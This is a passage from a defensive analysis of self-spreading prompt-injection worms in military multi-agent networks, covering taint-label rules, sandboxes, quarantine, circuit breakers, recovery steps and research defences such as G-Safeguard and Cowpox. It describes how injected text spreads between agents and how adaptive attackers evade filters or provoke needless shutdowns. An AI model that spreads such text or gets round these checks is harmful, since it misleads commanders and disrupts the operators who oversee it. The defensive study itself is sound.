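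Zha and Wang prove that, under RTW-A, no attacker's text can complete the whole sequence, however many agents or files it passes through. The proof covers two cases. If the text comes back from a file, the software blocks the reading. If it arrives from outside for the first time, the software allows the reading but blocks the action that would follow.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The software checks every high-risk action and every reading that could influence a model.
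- Labels survive restarts and stay with the data, even if a file's name changes.
- The system can tell at the start which files are clean.
- Only something outside the model can remove a label.
- Everything a model writes after reading outside text counts as tainted.

Under these assumptions, the theorem follows almost directly from the rules. Proving it is a useful check that the rules fit together, but the hard part is building a network where the assumptions hold. Peters-Gill and colleagues found attacks that succeeded because one agent treated another's summary as a trusted order. RTW-A would prevent these attacks only if the taint label was passed on with the summary.

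The proof also assumes that the software denies high-risk actions, but the design allows a person to approve them. An officer who approves a poisoned message in a hurry lets the sequence continue. Answering a user is not on Zha and Wang's list of high-risk actions, so the theorem does not rule out misleading advice to a commander.

Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on only one of their three frameworks. They report that it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting ordinary work. They don't give the number of trials or measure how much the checks slow agents down, and they report no new attacks designed to get around RTW-A.

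This defence could severely restrict agents on an intelligence network. If a planning agent reads 20 entries a day and 5% of entries are tainted (invented numbers), it has a 64% chance of reading at least one tainted entry each day (1 − 0.95²⁰). The software would then have to refuse the entry or stop the agent from messaging other agents until someone clears its context. The summarising agent in the captured-document example would be restricted even more. Everything it reads comes from outside, so it would need approval for every report it adds to the shared data layer.

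Zha and Wang allow software to remove a label by extracting limited, checked information from the text. Much of RTW-A's usefulness would therefore probably depend on fixed-format messages.

### Written rules and a sandbox

*AgentWorm* tested protective instructions that OpenClaw users had written for their agents, as well as the platform's own security controls. It reports that the sandbox fully protected against this worm by undoing any change to an agent's instruction files. The paper concludes that preventing a large outbreak requires architectural controls of this kind.

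This seems to conflict with *Mind Viruses*, where a one-paragraph warning made agents almost immune, but the two papers tested different attacks and different models. *AgentWorm* used repeated attempts and poisoned add-on packages. A warning that protects Claude Haiku 4.5 might also do much less for MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model in *AgentWorm*. No one can safely assume that the warning will work on another model without testing it there.

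The sandbox result also depends on how the worm spreads. In Zha and Wang's tests, text still spread through messages when agents couldn't write files. A sandbox around each agent would not remove text from a shared data layer either, because that layer is outside the sandbox. Sandboxing also discards useful notes along with harmful ones, so a planning agent would start each session without what it learned in the last.

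### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against attacks that were not designed to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

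Lee and Tiwari's marking mostly failed after one change to the attack, which is a small example of the same problem. The warning in *Mind Viruses* has had a tougher test, but a state could run a much larger search for wording that gets past it. This objection applies less to RTW-A and the sandbox because better wording doesn't change a rule in ordinary software. An attacker would have to find a file or message that the software fails to check, or persuade a person to approve something.

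A defence that lets some injections through can still stop an outbreak. In the earlier example with ten readers per agent and an R of 2, a filter that catches 60% of the copies lowers R to 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. But if the attacker rewrites the text so that the filter catches only 10%, R rises to 1.8. A single test result is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe, especially if the attacker can get a copy of the filter.

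An enemy rehearsing an attack on the public version of a model would have to guess at the warning or filter. Keeping the exact wording of a warning secret might therefore help a little, but relying on that secrecy would be risky.

### What a military network may lack

| Measure | What it needs | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Donkey | Access to each model's input and output | Staff with time to check alarms |
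| LLM Tagging with marking | Software that labels every agent's messages in the same way | A common software base |
| Warning | Control over each agent's standing instructions | Authority over allies' agents |
| RTW-A | Checks on every relevant reading and action, and labels that stay with the data | A common software base, and a link to someone who can approve actions |
| Sandbox | Agents that can work without lasting changes to their files | A safe place for notes they need to keep |

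Most of these measures need little bandwidth. A warning is stored with the agent, a name tag adds a few characters to a message, and Virtual Donkey can run on the same machine as the assistant. Jamming makes requests for approval harder to handle. A unit that has lost contact with headquarters must either approve its agents' actions itself or do without them.

The lack of a common software base matters more on networks that combine many applications, such as Next Generation Command and Control. If one application drops the taint label when it saves a report, the next agent will treat the report as clean. The Army would have to test whether each application keeps the label, and test again after updates.

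A force can't install a warning or a sandbox on an ally's agents, but it can label every report from that ally as tainted on arrival. This protects its own agents without the ally's cooperation. However, those agents lose their high-risk powers, or need approval to use them, whenever they read an allied report, which in a coalition operation may be all day.

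## Quarantine, circuit breakers and recovery during operations

Some infected text will probably get past any filter, warning or label, and a headquarters then has to stop it from spreading while the fighting continues. The usual response to malware is quarantine, cutting an agent or data store off from the others until somebody has checked it. But if the agent keeps a brigade's map up to date, disconnecting it leaves the brigade without a current picture of the battle.

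Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, is worried that agents could cause a similar loss by changing network settings in ways he doesn't understand. DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) quotes him as refusing to risk "severing communications while we've got troops in contact". A defender who cuts a link to stop an infection would do the same harm to soldiers who depend on it.

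An enemy could also provoke a disconnection on purpose with text that looks enough like a worm to set off the alarms. Such text is easier to write than a working worm because no model has to obey it.

### How much time there is

If infections double every ten minutes, one infected agent becomes 4 in 20 minutes and 64 in an hour (2⁶). In a network of 1,000 agents where any agent can infect any other, half would be infected after about 100 minutes.

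The ten-minute doubling time is invented, and real growth may be much slower. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infections grew roughly linearly, which would leave defenders far more time. But the example shows how far an infection can spread while defenders wait for permission. If a duty officer can act within ten minutes and a higher headquarters needs 40, leaving the decision to the higher headquarters means 16 infected agents instead of 2.

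### What to cut

The first two measures below affect a single agent, and the other three affect many. The last column is a suggestion, based on who would bear the loss.

| Measure | What stops | What the force loses | Who could authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent | Everything the agent does | Its work, including any map or summary it maintains | The unit's duty officer |
| Cut the agent's writing but keep its reading | New copies from that agent | Its reports to other agents | Software, which then alerts the duty officer |
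| Freeze a shared store | New copies in the store | New reports, for every unit that uses the store | The headquarters that runs the store |
| Cut a link between units | Spread from one unit to the other | The shared picture and some coordination | The commander of both units |
| Fall back to human staff and voice | Spread between agents | Most of the speed and volume of the agents' work | The force commander |

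Stopping an agent makes sense if its work can wait, as with one that drafts briefings. But stopping it doesn't remove the text it has already written, which other agents can still read.

Blocking only the agent's write access is less disruptive than disconnecting it completely, because its user can still see the map. The user should know about the block. An infected planning agent that can't message other agents can still show its officer a wrong target, so the block also has to cover the tasks it proposes.

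A freeze stops agents from adding entries to a store, but they can still read the poisoned ones already there, so the freeze would also have to hide everything written since the infection probably began. During the freeze, the operational picture goes out of date. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h can be 20 km from its last reported position after half an hour.

Cutting a link protects a neighbouring unit only if that unit is still clean, and staff may not know at the time whether it is. On a link that carries both kinds of message, staff could block free text and let through fixed-format messages such as position reports. That would preserve most of the map, and it is probably the best compromise wherever the software can separate the two.

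American units already prepare for lost communications with a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. Such a plan works well when a radio goes silent, but an infected network keeps delivering messages, some of them wrong, so somebody has to decide to stop trusting it. The alternate means also must not depend on the same agents, because a backup link to the same shared store would deliver the same injected text.

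Voice avoids that problem but is slow. People working without Maven would have to ignore nearly all the text it takes in. They would also need to be in practice, and they get less practice as the agents take over more of the routine work.

### Isolating agents by their place in the network

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests an automatic way to block an agent's outgoing messages. After each round of messages, the software builds a graph in which each point represents an agent and what it has written so far, and each line represents an exchange between two agents. A graph neural network uses information about each agent and its neighbours to estimate how likely that agent is to be under attack. For the next round, the software blocks messages from the suspected agents but still lets them receive messages.

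The researchers trained the detector on teams of eight agents and then tested it on teams of 20 to 80 without retraining. After three rounds in the team of 80, 2.2% of agents gave wrong or harmful answers, compared with 22.8% without the defence. In a team of 65, the figures were 11.5% with the defence and 50.8% without it.

The defence didn't always help. When the attack came through a tool and the agents ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, more of them misbehaved with the defence than without it in all four network layouts (in a chain, 29.2% compared with 20.8%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents have already succumbed by the time the software finds an attacker. *SAIGuard*, a June 2026 successor, is meant to be proactive by simulating the agents' communication.

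In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned some agents to argue for wrong answers to quiz questions and counted how many other agents adopted those answers. None of the experiments involved self-copying text, and all the models date from 2024. A worm that copies itself word for word might be easier to detect than a bad argument, but a worm hidden in routine reports might be harder to detect.

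*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that attackers had converted. If a defence dealt only with the original attackers, the converted agents kept spreading the false content. By the third round, tool attacks succeeded 30% more often, and attacks on memory 11% more often, than when the defence dealt with both groups. A headquarters that finds the first infected agent and stops there would have the same problem.

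INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of a clean agent and uses a language model to remove malicious content from the replies of agents the attackers have converted. Replacement works when all the agents answer the same question, but in a headquarters, a copy of the agent that handles supplies can't do the work of the one that plans strikes.

In tests, cutting agents off also protected the team of agents less well than repairing the damage. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that traces harmful text back to where it first entered, cleans that source, and then reruns every agent that depended on it, in the original order. When the researchers cut agents off instead, slightly more agents stayed compromised. The share of tasks on which the team as a whole withstood the attack fell from 96.7% to 86.7% for tool attacks and from 93.3% to 85.0% for attacks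 on memory. In military use, rerunning the agents could correct a brigade's assessments but couldn't undo a strike that had already happened.

Each team reports that its own method works best, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini in random networks, INFA-Guard left 2.1% of agents compromised by tool attacks. When Yan and colleagues ran it with the same model and attack dataset, the figure was 17.7%. The two set-ups differed, since the rates without a defence were also different (67.5% and 48.3%).

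### Where to set the limit

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that stops an agent or a link when a measurement passes a limit, such as the number of alarms a filter raises in ten minutes. A lower limit catches outbreaks earlier but causes more unnecessary stops.

Suppose a filter catches every infected message and also raises an average of three false alarms every ten minutes, at random. One agent is infected at first, the number doubles every ten minutes, and each infected agent sends one infected message in that time. (All of these numbers are invented.)

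| Alarms in ten minutes that trip the breaker | False stops | Infected agents when it most likely trips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 27 a day | 2 |
| 8 | About 12 a week | 8 |
| 12 | About one every three months | 16 |

With a limit of 5 alarms in ten minutes, false alarms would cut the link about once an hour, and staff would soon switch the breaker off. A limit of 12 hardly ever causes a false stop, but it lets a fast outbreak reach 16 agents and can be slow to catch a small one. If the infection stayed at four agents, the breaker would take an average of 14 hours to trip.

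The limit also determines how easily an enemy can trigger a stop. Even with a limit of 12, about nine suspicious-looking messages in ten minutes would usually be enough.

Real detectors involve the same trade-off. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, had a model check agents' answers for malicious content. With one check per answer, it missed 12.5% and raised 2.8% false alarms. With three checks, any one of which could raise the alarm, it missed only 3.0%, but false alarms rose to 7.9%. (In both cases the two error rates and the accuracy add up to 100%, so these are apparently shares of all the answers tested. The miss rate among malicious answers alone would be higher.)

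A force could avoid some of this by letting small alarms trigger only small measures. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". The advice concerns systems exposed to the internet, but it suits agents too. Passing a low alarm threshold could automatically block one agent from writing, while a person would decide whether to cut the link between two brigades. An unnecessary automatic block would then delay a few reports, and an enemy who provoked one would gain very little.

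### Why restarting the agents isn't enough

Restarting an infected agent clears its context but leaves copies of the injected prompt in its files and in shared stores. Suppose ten agents use a store that contains one poisoned entry, and each has a 10% chance per hour of retrieving the entry and obeying it. If staff restart all ten but don't clean the store, the chance that at least one is reinfected within an hour is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That agent then adds new copies to the store.

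Cleaning the store while infected agents can still write to it fails for the same reason. Staff therefore have to cut the writing of every suspect agent before they begin, and then work in this order:

1. Save copies of the agents' contexts, notes, messages and logs before anyone restarts anything, because a restart erases the context. These copies are carriers too. If an analyst asks another agent to summarise them, that agent may become infected, so they belong somewhere that no working agent can read.
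2. Find every carrier. A search for the known wording finds exact copies but misses translations and paraphrases. Logs of what each agent read, and what it wrote afterwards, can lead to those. The agents that exchanged messages with a known victim are a good place to start, since Zhou and colleagues point out that converted agents are usually close to the source in the network.
3. Clean the shared stores, and only then the agents. An agent that comes back too early will read the poisoned entries again.
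4. Restore damaged files from a copy older than the infection. The copy has to predate the arrival of the poisoned document, which may have sat unread for weeks before any agent misbehaved.
5. Let the agents back in stages. They could start with reading only, then write to a few others, and then to everyone. Before that, staff should test the saved text on an isolated copy of the agents, because the same document will work again if nothing has changed.

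Restoring an old backup can erase a lot of information. If a poisoned document arrives at 9:00 on Monday, staff notice it at 15:00 on Tuesday, and the last clean backup dates from 6:00 on Monday, restoring that backup erases 33 hours of reports. Software could check the fixed-format messages from that period and restore them automatically, but somebody would have to examine the free text more closely. The Australian guidance recommends backups that are recent, tested and protected from changes. A recent backup may contain the injected text, so a force would also have to keep several older ones.

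The right length for each stage of readmission is also hard to judge. If agents open a template only once a day, an hour without alarms is weak evidence that it is clean. A lack of alarms is similarly weak evidence about a unit that was out of contact during the clean-up, so its stored reports should go into quarantine when it reconnects, before they synchronise with everyone else's.

### Spreading a cure

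Cowpox spreads a cure through the agents' own conversations. It defends against the poisoned image in *Agent Smith*, which spreads because the agents' retrieval software ranks it above all others. A few agents run the Cowpox software. When one of them receives a suspicious image, it makes a harmless image that the retrieval software ranks even higher. Infected agents that receive this image retrieve it instead of the poisoned one, behave normally again, and pass it on.

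Wu and colleagues tested this with 128 agents, four of which ran Cowpox. Without Cowpox, at least 99% of the agents were infected at the peak, and 94–99% were still infected in round 50. With it, the peak was between 55% and 78%, depending on the attack, and at most about 3% were still infected by round 50. But 84–92% of the agents had been infected at some point by round 32, so Cowpox was much better at ending the outbreak than at preventing infections. With 16 agents running Cowpox instead of four, the peak fell to about 40%.

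In their mathematical model, the infection dies out if the cure converts infected agents faster than the poisoned image converts cured ones. They also argue that a cure exists for every such infection, because the cure only has to rank highly, while a poisoned image must also cause harm. This is a reasonable argument that the cure is easier to make, but defenders also need to find it in time. In one test, the attacker studied the cure to improve the poisoned image and caused a second outbreak, though its peak was much lower than that of the first.

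Cowpox can't fully recover the information that agents lose during the cure. One of its two methods limits the loss by building the cure from the poisoned image, and agents' answers about the resulting image were close to those about the original, harmless one. Cowpox also tends to fill conversations with one or two cure images. All the tests used one simulated environment where every agent ran the same small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Nobody knows whether a text version would work as well. In *Mind Viruses*, warned agents often persuaded an infected partner to delete the self-copying text, which is a little like a cure, except that the warning didn't spread.

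A military commander might also hesitate to release a cure that spreads from agent to agent without approval at each step, because it could reach allies' agents and an enemy could disguise the next attack as a cure. Deleting the poisoned entries is simpler on a network that the force controls. A spreading cure would be more useful where defenders control only a few of the agents, as in a coalition.

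### Official guidance and rehearsal

On 1 May 2026, the US civilian cyber security agency CISA and five partner agencies, including the US defence department's NSA, released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), covers many components of quarantine and recovery. It recommends separating high-risk agents from the rest, automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, keeping versions that operators can roll back to, and denying agents write access to logs. For the overall design, it refers readers to the zero-trust architecture of NIST, the US standards institute, under which no user or device is trusted just because it is inside the network.

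The guidance also advises organisations to develop and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise", but gives little detail on what those procedures should include. For example, it doesn't set out the order in which to clean stores and agents.

The guidance recommends that agents stop by default and refer uncertain situations to a person. This is sensible in an office but would need changes for use in battle, where an enemy can deliberately create uncertainty to make agents stop. The guidance also recommends "graceful degradation", in which agents keep some functions when others fail. This is closer to what a headquarters needs, and one way to do it is to block an agent from writing while still letting it read.

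The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Less than eight weeks after they gave this advice, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which it had planned since January and whose agents are meant to help commanders choose targets. Because this goes beyond what its own agency advises, the Pentagon needs a tested recovery plan more than most organisations do.

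Stanton wants cyber troops to train on their systems as combat troops train with their weapons. He also suggests using digital twins, which are detailed software copies of a network, to forecast what an agent will do there. Trainers could safely release a self-copying instruction in a digital twin and measure how long staff take to notice it and decide what to cut off, how many carriers they miss, and how long the headquarters can work by voice before it falls behind.
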